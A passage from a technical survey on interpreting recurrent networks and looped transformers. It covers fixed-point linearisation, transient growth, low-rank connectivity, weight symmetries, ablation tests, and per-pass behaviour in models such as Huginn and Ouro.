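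Hannagan froze the memory at one step and repeated the update until the state settled, which it did in 3,055 of 3,072 cases. The largest eigenvalue at these fixed points was typically 0.15, so a single step takes the state most of the way to the fixed point. By then the memory has changed and the fixed point has moved, so the state follows it one step behind. The state's average distance was 41.4 from the current fixed point but only 5.9 from the previous one.

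These eigenvalues would be misleading on their own. A value of 0.15 corresponds to a memory of half a step, but the network's real memory is in the record that the analysis held constant. When Hannagan froze the state after step 10 and let the record keep growing, final accuracy fell from 73% to 2–3%. The answer therefore depends on the series of states the network passes through, which no single fixed point describes. The study covers only image classification, and it examines one trained ImageNet model in detail, plus two small models.

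### Growth before decay

Eigenvalues describe what happens in the long run, and a disturbance can grow a great deal before it fades. This happens if the Jacobian is non-normal, meaning that its eigenvectors aren't at right angles. An extreme case is

J = [[0.9, 10], [0, 0.9]]

A disturbance of 1 in unit 2 passes into unit 1 with a weight of 10, and after k steps unit 1 holds 10k × 0.9^(k−1). This value grows before it decays, although both eigenvalues are 0.9, which suggests steady decay and a memory of 9.5 steps.

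| Step | Unit 1 | Unit 2 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 1 |
| 1 | 10 | 0.9 |
| 10 | 38.7 | 0.35 |
| 30 | 14.1 | 0.04 |
| 63 | 0.9 | 0.001 |

The disturbance takes 63 steps to fall below its original size. If the network has to answer at step 10, its output depends on the growth, and the eventual decay is irrelevant. (This matrix also has only one independent eigenvector, so an analyst can't split every disturbance into modes.)

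Computing the largest singular value as well solves this, because it is the most that one step can stretch any disturbance. For this matrix it is about 10.1. In the Continuous Thought Machine, Hannagan found a typical value of 3.2 and a maximum of 74, even though every eigenvalue was below 1. Random disturbances typically shrank to about 0.07 of their size, so testing them would have missed this growth. The singular values of J², J³ and higher powers show how long the growth lasts.

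Training strengthened the effect. The ratio of the largest singular value to the largest eigenvalue was about 7 in a network with an untrained recurrent part and about 23 after training. The function of this growth is unclear. Hannagan found that it doesn't explain the waves of activity that travel across the units. In a small version trained on handwritten digits, no disturbance grew.

### Eigenvalues of size one

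The Hartman–Grobman theorem justifies linearisation mathematically. As Smith and colleagues explain, it guarantees that a nonlinear system behaves qualitatively like its linearisation near a fixed point, but only if the point is hyperbolic. In a network that updates in discrete steps, a fixed point is hyperbolic when no eigenvalue has a magnitude of exactly 1.

When the gain at a fixed point is exactly 1, the linear model can't show whether a disturbance will shrink or grow, because that depends on terms the model leaves out. The updates h' = tanh(h) and h' = h + h³ both have a gain of 1 at zero, so the linear model predicts that a disturbance will stay the same size. But under the first update, a state of 0.5 falls to about 0.12 after 100 steps, while under the second, any disturbance grows.

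This is awkward for studying memory because the modes that store information have eigenvalues close to 1. Smith and colleagues say that it hasn't seemed to cause major problems in practice. That is plausible for tasks of limited length, where slow decay and perfect storage look alike. To support a claim that a network can hold a value indefinitely, the analyst should run the full network for much longer than the task requires.

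### Linear models trained alongside the network

The standard method produces a list of fixed points but doesn't specify which one to use for a given state. Analysts usually take the nearest, which may be the wrong one. Smith and colleagues avoid this choice by training a second system together with the recurrent network. In this system, a small feed-forward network takes the current state and outputs a point, and the recurrent network is linearised there to compute the next state. Two extra penalties in training push the points to be nearly fixed and the two systems to stay close together. The resulting linear model can switch to a new point at every step and run through a whole sequence without correction.

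The test task was a choice between two noisy input streams, labelled motion and colour. A context signal told the network which stream to add up. In each context, the linearised network had one mode with an eigenvalue of 1. Its left eigenvector lined up with the relevant stream and was nearly at right angles to the other, so the network added up the relevant stream and ignored the other. The recurrent weights were the same in both contexts, but the context signal changed the slopes of the units' activation functions, which changed the Jacobian.

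However, joint training can change the network under study. A GRU trained on the three-bit memory task in the usual way had stable fixed points with saddles between them, like the original network. With joint training, it had eight points whose slowest eigenvalues were close to 1, and the saddles were gone. This happened even when joint training began from the weights of the already trained GRU. Joint training hardly changed the solution on the two-stream task. The method is therefore good for building a network that is easier to read, but its results don't necessarily apply to an already trained network.

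### Curved surfaces instead of linear models

In *Data-Driven Reduced Modeling of Recurrent Neural Networks*, Marraffa, Krause and colleagues (2025) object that analysts choose the threshold for slow points subjectively, and that a linear model can't describe a region containing several fixed points. They replace the linear model with a spectral submanifold, a curved surface that is tangent to the slow modes at a fixed point and extends beyond the region where linearisation works. Nearby states quickly approach the surface and then move along it. Its equations are polynomials in one or two variables, which they fit to simulated trajectories.

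In their first example, Marraffa and colleagues reduced a 100-unit network to one variable. Earlier researchers had trained this network on a similar two-stream task and explained it by a line attractor. With a steady input, the reduced system has a stable fixed point for each answer and an unstable one between them. Changing the input moves the unstable point and so changes which starting states lead to each answer.

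The one-unit network works in the same way. With no input, a state of −0.1 falls towards −0.96. A constant input of 0.2 moves the unstable point from 0 to about −0.2, so the same state is now above it and rises towards the positive stable point.

A second network, with 256 units, had to remember an angle. Earlier work had described its memory as a ring of slow points. Marraffa and colleagues found just two fixed points on the ring, one stable and one unstable, with slow paths running from the unstable point to the stable one on both sides. Given enough time, almost every remembered angle would drift to the same value. A tiny change in the weights would break up a true ring of fixed points, but a ring with this arrangement survives small changes, which may be why such rings are common in trained networks. The two descriptions are hard to tell apart during a trial, but they imply different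 behaviour over longer delays.

The method needs at least one known fixed point, and the basic theory requires that point to be hyperbolic. The slow modes also have to be clearly slower than the rest, and certain whole-number combinations of eigenvalues must not equal other eigenvalues. The normalised error along test trajectories was 0.03 to 0.05 for the two-stream network and about 0.5 for a sine-wave generator, although the generator's reduced model oscillated at 1.92 Hz, close to the true 1.91 Hz.

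### Modes and single weights

Fixed-point analysis describes the combined effect of all the weights near a particular state, but not the role of each weight. The two are the same in the one-unit network, because its Jacobian contains only one weight. In a larger network, each mode generally depends on many weights and on the slopes of many units.

Different weights can produce the same eigenvalues. The matrices [[1, 0.5], [0, 0.5]] and [[0.75, 0.25], [0.25, 0.75]] differ in every entry, but both have eigenvalues 1 and 0.5. Each stores one combination of the two units permanently and halves another at every step. Similarly, according to *The Forward-Backward Disconnect*, networks trained on the same task can have very different weights and still share the same arrangement of fixed points.

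Training the three-bit memory changed only its output weights, whose results fed back into the network, and left the random connections between the 1,000 units as they were. Those connections help determine where the 26 fixed points lie and how stable they are, but training didn't give any individual connection a specific function.

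## Tracing the dynamics back to the weights

Sussillo and Barak's three-bit memory network has fixed random connections and three feedback loops, one through each output. Training changed only the loops, so the network is easier to interpret when they are considered separately from the fixed connections. Mastrogiuseppe and Ostojic (2017), in *Linking connectivity, dynamics and computations in low-rank recurrent neural networks*, point out that each such loop is mathematically the same as adding a rank-one matrix, a matrix built from a single pair of vectors. Everything training changed is therefore contained in three pairs of vectors. Mastrogiuseppe and Ostojic studied networks with this structure because the networks' dynamics follow directly from the vectors.

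### One pair of vectors

Suppose that a network of N units has the recurrent weights

W_ij = m_i n_j / N

and the update

h_{t+1} = W tanh(h_t)

Here h holds each unit's input, before tanh acts on it. For unit i, the update is

h_{t+1,i} = m_i × (1/N) Σ_j n_j tanh(h_{t,j})

The sum is the same for every unit i, so we can call it k. After one step the whole state equals k times the vector m, wherever it started. Putting h_j = m_j k back into the sum gives

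k' = (1/N) Σ_j n_j tanh(m_j k)

where k' is the next value of k. The vector n sets how the units' activity combines into k, and m sets how k spreads back to the units. The reduction is exact for any number of units.

If every m_j is 1 and every n_j is 2, the rule becomes k' = 2 tanh(k), which has fixed points at 0 and about ±1.91. This is the one-unit memory from the last section with its state rescaled (k is twice that network's h), so zero is again unstable and the other two points are attractors. With 1,000 units, the network stores one bit using a million weights of 0.002 each. If we set one weight to zero while k is at 1.91, the input to the receiving unit falls by about 0.002 and the inputs to all the others change by less than a millionth.

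Whether the network can store a memory depends on the overlap of the two vectors, (1/N) Σ_j m_j n_j. For small k, tanh(m_j k) is close to m_j k, so each step multiplies k by approximately the overlap. Here the overlap is 2. If every n_j were 0.9, the overlap would be 0.9, k would shrink to zero from any starting value, and the network would store nothing. Mastrogiuseppe and Ostojic find that their networks also have two stable states only if the overlap is large enough (above 1 when the random weights are weak). An overlap above 1 is a property of W that explains the memory without assigning a meaning to any single entry.

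The entries can even change sign without affecting the memory. Let n_j be 5 for half of the units and −1 for the other half, which makes the weights 0.005 and −0.001. The average of n_j is still 2 and m hasn't changed, so k' = 2 tanh(k) as before. Once the state lies along m, every unit behaves exactly as it did in the first network, although someone reading the matrix entry by entry would conclude that half of the units inhibit the rest.

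### Reading the vectors together with the input

The two networks stop being equivalent when an outside input reaches only some of the units. Suppose both start at k = −1.91 and half of the units receive a constant input of 0.5. In the first network, k settles at −1.81, so the network keeps the bit. In the second, if the input goes to the units with n_j = 5, k becomes positive after 14 steps. The input overlaps with n by 0.5 in the first network and by 1.25 in the second. Examining only the recurrent weights and the undisturbed memory would miss this difference, so the analysis should include the input vectors from the start.

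Inputs can also reveal structure that spontaneous activity does not. Mastrogiuseppe and Ostojic show that if m and n are at right angles, and so have zero overlap, the network's spontaneous activity shows no sign of either vector. But an input that overlaps with n produces activity along m.

The random weights in their networks make the structure in W harder to see but not necessarily less effective. With 1,000 units and a random part of strength 0.5, a typical random weight is about 0.016, eight times the size of the 0.002 weights that store the bit. The random weights shift each unit's input by a different amount, so single units look irregular while the population still follows m. Stronger random weights weaken the organised activity and eventually make the network chaotic.

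### More than one pair

A matrix of rank R is a sum of R such pairs, and R numbers then replace k. Beiran, Dubreuil and colleagues (2020), in *Shaping dynamics with multiple populations in low-rank recurrent networks*, note that the nonzero eigenvalues of W equal those of a small R × R matrix of overlaps between the m and n vectors. For example, a 1,000-unit network with the overlap matrix

[[0.68, −0.37], [0.37, 0.68]]

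has the eigenvalues 0.68 ± 0.37i and no other nonzero ones. While its activity is small enough for tanh to be nearly linear, it rotates and shrinks two stored numbers just as the three-step memory network with two units did.

The overlaps don't fully determine the dynamics, because tanh flattens large inputs, and units with different m reach that flattening at different points. Beiran and colleagues therefore divide the units into populations, each with its own statistics for the entries of m, n and the input vectors. They found that the rank sets how many numbers describe the dynamics, and the populations shape how those numbers change over time. A single population with normally distributed entries can produce at most two stable fixed points, whatever the rank. The three-bit memory needs eight, so a low-rank version of it would need several populations. With enough populations, a network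 of rank R can approximate any R-dimensional dynamical system.

The vectors are not unique, since doubling m and halving n leaves W unchanged and halves k. For higher ranks, an analyst can also mix the pairs without changing W. Beiran and colleagues prevent this mixing by using the singular value decomposition, which makes the m vectors perpendicular to each other, and likewise the n vectors. Once the lengths of the m vectors are fixed, only the sign of each pair remains free, unless two singular values are equal.

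For a trained network, the analyst would start with the singular value decomposition of W, or of the change in W during training if the initial weights were large and random. The analyst would keep the largest few terms, run the task with the reduced matrix and add terms until performance returns. They would then compute the overlaps among the remaining vectors, the input weights and the readout. Finally, they would change an overlap and check that the behaviour changes as the reduced equations predict. This often works because training tends to produce approximately low-rank recurrent weights, with a rank roughly proportional to the number of dimensions in the task, as Qian and Pehlevan (2026) explain in *Efficiency and robustness partition the solution space for memory in recurrent networks*, citing earlier work.

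The rank also depends on how much of the activity the analyst treats as noise. Pals, Sağtekin and colleagues (2024), in *Inferring stochastic low-rank recurrent neural networks from neural data*, fitted recurrent networks to electrical recordings from 64 sites on the scalp. With random disturbances at each step, networks with three dimensions reproduced the recordings about as well as an earlier method that had no randomness in its dynamics and needed 16.

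### Finding every fixed point

Low rank also removes a weakness of the usual fixed-point search, which can't show that it has found every fixed point. For a network of N ReLU units, checking every pattern of active units would require solving 2^N linear systems. Pals and colleagues prove that for a fixed rank R, this number grows only in proportion to N^R.

The proof relies on the state of a rank-two network staying on a plane when the input doesn't change. Each unit switches on or off when the state crosses one line in that plane, and N lines cut a plane into at most 1 + N + N(N − 1)/2 regions. For 16 units that is 137 regions instead of 65,536 possible on/off patterns, and for 100 units it is 5,051 instead of about 10^30. At rank five, 100 units still allow up to about 79 million regions, so the method suits small ranks.

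Pals and colleagues tested the exact method on a rank-two network that remembered an angle, and it found all 17 fixed points. An approximate search that solved the same number of linear systems generally missed some of them, although it can be faster in other networks. The exact method is worth the extra restriction on the network when a claim about W depends on there being no other fixed points, such as the claim that a network can hold only two values.

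### How much nonlinearity a task needs

Training a network in which few units can switch also makes its dynamics easier to trace to the weights. *Uncovering the Computational Roles of Nonlinearity in Sequence Modeling Using Almost-Linear RNNs* (Brenner and Koppe, 2026) used networks in which only P units apply ReLU and the rest are linear. These networks have at most 2^P Jacobians. With P = 1 there are two, and they differ only in the weights leaving the one ReLU unit. All the other weights pass on their units' values in the same way at every step.

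Varying P shows where a task needs nonlinearity. On movie reviews, networks with no ReLU units classified about as well as networks with 100, and a single slow direction accounted for 98% of the variation in the state. This is the same running score that Maheswaranathan and colleagues found in ordinary networks. In the addition task, the network receives a stream of random numbers, two of them marked, and has to output the sum of the marked pair. A linear network must fail at this, because raising one of the numbers by 1 changes its output by the same amount whether or not that number is marked. Adding one ReLU unit reduced the error by orders of magnitude, because the unit could switch the network onto a different path when a mark arrived.

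Linear networks did better than chance at repeating eight symbols after a 200-step delay, but they never solved the task reliably. With one ReLU unit, networks often achieved perfect recall, but accuracy fell as more were added. In a network that Brenner and Koppe examined closely, the ReLU unit's state separated two linear regimes, one for reading and writing the symbols and one for storing them during the delay.

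They also trained networks on 11 tasks at once. Linear networks solved two of them. Some of the other tasks came in pairs, such as responding towards a stimulus and responding away from it. A linear network can learn either response alone but can't reverse the response when the context changes. Adding a single ReLU unit made the reversal possible, and the same unit was used for several pairs of tasks. With 20 training examples per task, networks with one to eight ReLU units did better than fully nonlinear ones. With 500, the fully nonlinear networks were the most accurate, but they spread the tasks over separate regimes with little in common.

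This method builds networks that are easier to read rather than translating an existing one, but it does suggest something to look for in existing networks. Brenner and Koppe found that fully nonlinear networks often pushed the activity of some units so far from zero that those units were effectively linear. An analyst who identifies such units can leave them out when counting the patterns of active units.

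### Changes to the weights that leave the function alone

Even a complete account of one matrix may describe only one of many that compute the same thing. *Parameter identifiability of a deep feedforward ReLU neural network* (2021) lists two operations that never change a ReLU network's function: reordering the hidden units, and rescaling a unit's incoming and outgoing weights as described earlier.

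In a recurrent network, a unit's outgoing weights are other units' incoming weights, and its self-connection is both. Neyshabur and colleagues prove that the allowed rescalings are

W_ij → (α_i / α_j) W_ij

with one positive factor α for each unit, together with matching changes to the input weights and the readout. In the unrolled chain an analyst could choose a different factor for every step, but the loop has to use the same one throughout. Take

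W = [[0.5, 0.2], [0.4, 0.6]]

and rescale unit 1 by a factor of 10. The result is

[[0.5, 2], [0.04, 0.6]]

The connection from unit 2 to unit 1 was half as strong as the reverse connection and is now 50 times as strong, but the network's outputs are identical. The self-connections and the product of the two cross-connections, 0.08, haven't changed. In general, the product of the weights around any closed loop stays the same, as does the product along any path from an input to an output. Comparisons between weights should use these products or first put the units on a common scale, as ARC did when it set the input weights to ±1.

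Tanh units cannot be rescaled this way, but an analyst can flip the sign of a unit along with all its incoming and outgoing weights. The self-connection again stays the same. *Sharp Covering-Number Bounds for Feedforward ReLU Networks via Parameter Symmetries* (2026) cites classical results showing that reordering units and flipping their signs are the only changes to the weights that preserve the function of a feed-forward tanh network. For a recurrent network with 16 tanh units, these two operations alone give about 10^18 equivalent versions. The sign of a connection between two different units therefore has no meaning until the analyst has fixed the signs of the units.

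ReLU networks can have further symmetries. The survey *Symmetry in Neural Network Parameter Spaces* (2025) calls them hidden symmetries and reports that whether they occur depends on the architecture and the particular weights. In the simplest case, given in *An Embedding of ReLU Networks and an Analysis of their Identifiability* (2021), a unit's incoming weights can take any value because all its outgoing weights are zero. In a recurrent network this also holds for a unit whose only outgoing connection is to itself, however large that connection is.

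An analyst can apply any invertible change of coordinates to the hidden state of a linear recurrent network and keep the outputs the same by adjusting W, the input weights and the readout. The two matrices at the end of the last section, which had the eigenvalues 1 and 0.5 but no entries in common, could therefore belong to the same linear network in different coordinates. Nonlinearities that act on each unit separately rule out most of these changes, which is one reason single units can have a meaning.

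### When only the final step counts

Reusing a matrix introduces an ambiguity of its own. If the output matters only after n steps, the task constrains W^n and not W. In the appendix to *Charting and Navigating the Space of Solutions for Recurrent Neural Networks* (2021), Turner, Dabholkar and Barak work this out for linear networks with two units and two steps. Suppose the two-step effect has to be

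W² = [[0.81, 0], [0, 0.25]]

If the task checks the output only after two steps, the diagonal entries of W can be 0.9 or −0.9 and 0.5 or −0.5, which gives four solutions. Weights of 0.9 and −0.9, for example, have opposite effects after one step but the same effect after two. Also checking the output after one step would remove the ambiguity.

In a feed-forward network with a separate matrix for each step, the first matrix could change gradually while the second compensated, so every solution would have others right next to it. With shared weights, the four matrices above have no intermediate versions that give the same W², so the initial weights can determine which one training reaches.

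The same thing happens in nonlinear networks. Turner and colleagues trained 10,000 two-unit tanh networks to move from the state (1, 0) to (0, 1) in a fixed time. Some settled at a stable point near the target, some circled near it indefinitely, and some passed through it at the right moment and then faded to zero. Training used only the state at the final moment, so it didn't distinguish between these solutions.

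### What different trained networks share

A comparison across architectures found much less variety. In *Universality and individuality in neural dynamics across large populations of recurrent networks* (2019), Maheswaranathan, Williams and colleagues trained 2,880 networks on each of three tasks: the three-bit memory task, producing sine waves of a requested frequency, and adding up one of two noisy streams. The networks covered every combination of four architectures, two activation functions, three sizes and four strengths of weight penalty, with 30 random starting points for each.

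They first compared the networks' patterns of activity, using a standard measure of how well a linear transformation can align two sets of recordings. The patterns differed systematically between architectures and between activation functions. The measure was also misleading about function, because trained ReLU networks resembled untrained ReLU networks more than they resembled trained tanh networks, even though only the trained networks could do the task.

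The fixed points were much more alike. For the three-bit memory, Maheswaranathan and colleagues started each network 100 times near every fixed point and recorded where it went, to map the possible transitions. The maps were very similar across architectures, though the comparison left out networks with an unusual number of fixed points, fewer than 10% of the total. On the task with two noisy streams, all architectures added up the relevant stream along a line of approximate fixed points, but the standard networks did this with a single mode and the gated ones with many. Claims about fixed points therefore carried over between these networks more reliably than claims about the number of modes.

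Turner and colleagues reached nearly the opposite conclusion with other tasks. They trained 400 standard networks on each of three tasks. In one, the network had to wait for as long as the gap between two earlier pulses. On this task, 93% of the standard networks learned one of four types of solution. One type timed the gap and the wait along the same path through the state space, and another used separate paths. Gated networks mostly learned other types of solution. The most common type among the GRUs never appeared in the 400 standard networks.

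Many of these differences became visible only outside the training range. In a task that required comparing two pulses separated by a delay, some networks held the first pulse as a nearly constant state and others as an oscillation. Both types answered correctly during training, but with longer delays and larger pulses, the oscillating network's answers began to oscillate too.

The two studies probably disagree because they used different tasks. Turner and colleagues also tried the task with two noisy streams and found only differences of degree. They suggest that tasks requiring a correct output at every moment leave less room for variety than tasks with one response at the end, which fits the two-step example above. Some features may also be more stable than others within a single task. *Multiple mechanisms of rhythm switching in recurrent neural networks* found several internal structures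 for the same task and training objective, but the group of units producing the slowest rhythm stayed relatively independent in most runs.

### Solutions that ordinary training doesn't find

Agreement among thousands of networks could also reflect a bias in the training method. *Discovering Alternative Solutions Beyond the Simplicity Bias in Recurrent Neural Networks* (Qian and Pehlevan, 2025) tested this by training one network normally and then a second with a penalty for resembling the first. The penalty was high if a linear transformation of the second network's activity could predict the first network's. It excluded the part of the activity that affects the output, since both networks had to produce the same answers. A third network was then penalized for resembling either of the first two.

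For comparison, they trained 40 ordinary networks per task from different starting points. On the task with two noisy streams, all 40 used the familiar lines of fixed points, whereas the penalised networks kept the running total in oscillating activity. On the three-bit memory, the second network had no stable fixed points at the eight stored combinations. The third had fixed points there, but they were unstable. On a task that required remembering an angle, the ordinary networks stored it as a position on a ring, while the second network stored it in a pattern that kept rotating.

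The new solutions usually performed slightly worse under training conditions, and the outputs of the three-bit networks had small but visible errors. Some did better when the noise was stronger or the memory period longer than usual. Two penalised networks per task are too few to show how common such solutions are, but they do show that a network can do these tasks, at least approximately, without the fixed points that ordinary training consistently produces. Finding the same structure in every trained network therefore doesn't establish that the task requires it.

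A preference for small weights explains part of this consistency. Qian and Pehlevan (2026) analysed a linear network that has to reproduce a pulse after a delay. If training keeps the weights as small as possible, the best solution is a rank-one matrix that holds the pulse in a single persistent direction. If training keeps the activity small instead, the best solutions have high rank and resemble a chain, in which the signal grows as it moves from one direction to the next.

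Two small networks, each run for three steps, show how differently weights can behave. The first has one unit with a self-connection of 1. Given an input of 1, it still holds 1 after three steps. The second has four units in a row, with a weight of 10 from each to the next. An input of 0.001 to the first unit becomes 0.01 in the second, 0.1 in the third and 1 in the fourth.

| | Single unit | Chain of four |
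|---|---|---|
| Output after three steps | 1 | 1 |
| Sum of squared recurrent weights | 1 | 300 |
| Sum of squared activity up to the output | 4 | 1.01 |
| Effect on the output of adding 0.001 to the first unit at the start | 0.001 | 1 |

The same weight carries the signal at every step in the single unit, whereas each weight in the chain carries it only once. The chain also shows why keeping only the directions with the most activity, a common shortcut, can fail. Nearly all of the chain's activity is in the last unit, but removing the first unit, whose activity never exceeds 0.001, destroys the output. Qian and Pehlevan likewise found that the directions with the most activity in their optimised networks were not those with the most influence on the output. The last row of the table also shows why these networks were the most sensitive to noise.

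### Removing couplings in Schur coordinates

A 2026 study tested directly which parts of a trained matrix a network can lose. Dräger (2026), in *Task-Restricted Symmetries in Recurrent Weight Space*, wrote the recurrent matrix of tanh networks as

W = Q T Qᵀ

This is the Schur decomposition. Q rotates the hidden state into new coordinates, possibly with a reflection. In these coordinates, T has the eigenvalues on its diagonal, with a two-by-two block for each complex pair, and zeros below. The entries above the diagonal are one-way couplings between directions. The matrix [[0.9, 10], [0, 0.9]] from the last section has this form. Setting its coupling of 10 to zero leaves both eigenvalues at 0.9 and removes the temporary growth.

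Dräger sorted the directions by the size of their eigenvalues and called those with eigenvalues within 10% of the largest the leading group. This divides the couplings into three blocks: those within the leading group, those within the remaining group, and those from the remaining group to the leading one. Dräger then set a block to zero, converted T back to W, and ran the network with its original input weights and readout. Training a new readout would instead have tested whether the information was still somewhere in the state.

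The first task was to read eight symbols, each made up of eight values of +1 or −1, and then replay them without further input. Dräger measured the share of correct values over 128 replayed symbols, so guessing would score 0.5. The table shows the results for a network with 72 units whose recurrent matrix started out orthogonal.

| Couplings removed | Replay accuracy |
|---|---|
| None | 1.00 |
| Within the remaining group | 1.00 |
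| Within the leading group | 0.876 |
| From the remaining to the leading group | 0.639 |
| All three | 0.624 |

(A separate table in the paper gives 0.634 for the fourth row.) Moving the boundary between the groups to 5% or 15% below the largest eigenvalue made no difference.

A second network with 72 units had a constraint that kept these couplings close to zero throughout training. It also replayed the symbols perfectly, and removing any of the blocks did not impair its performance. The couplings from the remaining group to the leading group were therefore necessary for the first network but not for the task.

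Dräger then trained 64-unit networks on three other tasks, three networks per task. Here the error is a fraction of the variation in the target, so always giving the average answer would produce an error of 1.

| Task | Error of the intact network | Rise without couplings within the remaining group | Rise without couplings from the remaining to the leading group |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three-bit memory | 0.005 | 0.05 | 0.09 |
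| Sine waves | 0.004 | 2.08 | 1.73 |
| Choice between two streams | 0.010 | 0.94 | 0.37 |

No block was safe to remove in every network. The block that the first copying network could lose without damage was the most important for sine waves and for choosing between streams.

Dräger cautions that the removals may have been harmless only because the tasks are simple and the networks use few directions of their hidden state. Removing a coupling between directions that the activity never enters would do no damage, even if the coupling would matter once something entered them. The experiments don't distinguish this explanation from the claim that the network can compute the same thing without the coupling. The harmless block was also small. In the copying network, the leading group had 64 directions and the remaining group had eight, so the block contained at most 28 of about 2,550 couplings.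 The study included only two networks for the copying task and none with gates.

A coupling T_ab adds Q_ia T_ab Q_jb to every entry W_ij, so removing it usually changes the whole weight matrix slightly. The method therefore tests whether the network depends on a connection between two directions. To learn about a single weight, the analyst still has to ablate that weight.

### Checks before claiming that a weight is needed

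An ablation that damages performance is evidence that the network, given its other weights, needs the ablated weight on the inputs tested. Before concluding more than that, an analyst should check that the result isn't due to the choice of coordinates or the size of the change. In ReLU networks, setting a weight to zero has the same effect under any rescaling, but subtracting the same amount from every weight doesn't, so partial reductions should be proportional to each weight.

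Comparisons between parts also need to correct for size. In the sine-wave networks, removing the couplings within the remaining group did more total damage than removing those from the remaining to the leading group. But when Dräger divided the damage by the share of T removed, the second block had the higher ratio, at 21.1 against 12.3. Judged by the total, the network depends more on the first block, but the ratio shows that it is more sensitive to changes in the second. Random changes of the same size elsewhere in the matrix are a useful baseline for both measures.

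If an ablation does no damage, the analyst should measure how much activity reaches the weight and how strongly the output responds to the unit the weight feeds into. Either measurement alone can be misleading. The first unit of the amplifying chain is almost silent, and a direction to which the output responds strongly may never receive any activity in the task. Longer sequences, stronger inputs and added noise can produce activity along unused directions. If ablating the weight then does damage, the weight has a function that the original test did not use.

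Showing that the task needs the weight requires new training. The analyst can hold the weight at zero and continue training the rest. If performance recovers, the task didn't need the weight. If it doesn't, the test also requires training from new starting points without the weight, because continued training may not reach solutions that are isolated from the current one. In a fully connected network, the numbering of the units is arbitrary, so removing one particular weight before training is rarely informative. It is more useful to test whether networks can do without a property such as a large overlap, a strong self-connection or the couplings between two groups.

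The number of runs limits what such a test can show. If training produces a certain type of solution in a fifth of its runs, 3 runs will miss it about half the time, 10 runs about 11% of the time, and 20 runs about 1% of the time. More runs won't find solutions that the training method never produces. To find those, the analyst has to change the method, for instance by penalising activity instead of weights, penalising similarity to the networks already found, or forbidding the structure that seems necessary.

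## Whether a looped transformer layer does the same job on each pass

A looped transformer runs the same layers over the same text many times, so an analyst can compare what a layer does on its third pass with what it does on its thirtieth. Some layers do almost exactly the same thing on every pass, while others change what they do between passes, and one model can contain both kinds.

### Huginn and Ouro

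Most of the evidence from language models concerns Huginn and Ouro. *Scaling up Test-Time Compute with Latent Reasoning* (Geiping, McLeish and colleagues, 2025) introduced Huginn, which has 3.5 billion parameters. The layers before its loop, the prelude, turn the text into vectors, and the layers after the loop, the coda, turn the loop's result into predictions. The looped core starts from a random state, and on every pass a matrix combines the current state with the prelude's output. Geiping and colleagues compare this repeated use of the prelude's output with gradient descent, which needs the data at every step.

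The number of passes varied randomly during Huginn's training, averaging 32, and only the output after the last pass counted towards the loss. The core receives no input indicating which pass it is on. When Geiping and colleagues added that information, the resulting models couldn't extrapolate to more passes.

Ouro loops its whole stack of layers (24 in the smaller version, 48 in the larger) four times, with nothing before or after the loop, and doesn't re-inject the text. Wang and Reid (2026), in *Looped Transformers under the Jacobian Lens*, stress another difference, that Ouro's training applied the output layer after every pass and penalised errors there. Each pass therefore has to end in a usable prediction.

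### Layers that settle into a cycle

Blayney and colleagues ran four looped models for 128 passes on 256 school maths problems. They measured how far each layer's output was from the same layer's output on the 128th pass.

| Model | Layers before, in and after the loop | Passes in training | Re-injects the text | Settles |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Huginn | 2, 4, 2 | 32 | Yes | Yes |
| Llama, converted to a looped model | 4, 6, 4 | 32 | Yes | Yes |
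| Parcae | 6, 6, 6 | 8 | Yes | Yes |
| Ouro | 0, 24, 0 | 4 | No | No |

In the three models that settled, each layer approached its own fixed point, so the state repeated the same cycle on every pass. This must happen whenever the whole block reaches a fixed point. For example, a block might have two layers that act on a single number. Layer 1 halves its input and adds 3, and layer 2 halves its input and adds 1.5. Starting from 0, the passes go as follows.

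| Pass | Output of layer 1 | Change made by layer 1 | Output of layer 2 | Change made by layer 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3 | +3 | 3 | 0 |
| 2 | 4.5 | +1.5 | 3.75 | −0.75 |
| 3 | 4.875 | +1.125 | 3.9375 | −0.9375 |
| Settled | 5 | +1 | 4 | −1 |

Once the block receives 4 and returns 4, layer 1 gets the same input on every later pass, so its output stays the same, and so does layer 2's.

Attention patterns also settle once the state does, because a layer computes its queries and keys from the state with fixed weights. Blayney and colleagues also prove that, while the state is still changing, the pattern changes from one pass to the next by at most Bκ/√d times the change in the layer's input. Here B limits the size of the inputs, κ is the size of the product of the query and key matrices, and d is the length of a query vector. Similar attention patterns across passes don't imply that the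 state has settled. Over Ouro's first eight passes, its attention patterns stayed similar from pass to pass although its states never settled.

The repeated jobs often resemble those in an ordinary transformer. In the converted Llama, how widely attention spreads over the text varies across layers in much the same way on every pass, and this pattern has a correlation of 0.89 with that of ordinary Llama. For Huginn the correlation is −0.24, so a layer can do the same job on each pass even when that job doesn't resemble one in an ordinary transformer.

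### The passes before settling

The two-layer example also shows that an analyst who recorded only late passes would see how the block maintains its answer but not how it got there. Once the state settles at its fixed point, layer 1 always adds 1 and layer 2 always subtracts 1. But on the first pass layer 1 added 3 and layer 2 changed nothing, and the early passes brought the state from 0 to nearly 4.

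Huginn makes much of its progress toward an answer in the early passes. Blayney and colleagues trained linear probes to pick the right answer to multiple-choice questions from its states, and the probes' accuracy rose steeply for about ten passes before levelling off.

Predictions also take different numbers of passes to settle at different tokens. Logan (2026), in *Per-Token Fixed-Point Convergence in Depth-Recurrent Transformers*, measured this in a small looped model trained with an average of eight passes. The prediction at a typical token stopped changing by pass 6, but predictions at a third of tokens were still changing at pass 7, and at a tenth of tokens at pass 8. Whitespace settled first and content words last. On the same pass, a layer can therefore be repeating itself at one token while still doing new work at another.

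According to *Beyond Depth Truncation* (2026), the size of Huginn's updates falls exponentially over the loop, from 0.92 to 0.019. But in a model that always makes eight passes, each pass changed the state by between 26% and 52% of its size, with no downward trend, and the passes performed geometrically distinct transformations.

Huginn's late passes keep recomputing the answer from the re-injected text even after a layer has settled, and the layer's constant state results from this recomputation. Wang and Reid cut off the re-injected text halfway through a run of 16 passes. Until then, the right answer had a median rank of about 11 among all the tokens in the vocabulary. The rank fell to 2,749 on the next pass and then to about 40,000, which is no better than chance. In another test, they replaced the re-injected text with that of a prompt differing in one word. The output switched to the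 new prompt's answer in all 30 cases, even when only the last four passes received the new text.

### Why Ouro drifts

Ouro's updates shrink from pass to pass, but its states keep moving away from where they were. Shrinking updates don't guarantee convergence. If pass r moves a state by 1/r, always in the same direction, the hundredth update is 0.01 long, but the state moves 3.35 between pass 4 and pass 128 and never converges. The distance to a much later state is a better test of convergence than the size of the latest update.

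When Ouro runs for more than the four passes it was trained with, its attention behaviour drifts and its performance gets worse. Huginn's performance stays level or improves when it runs for longer than usual.

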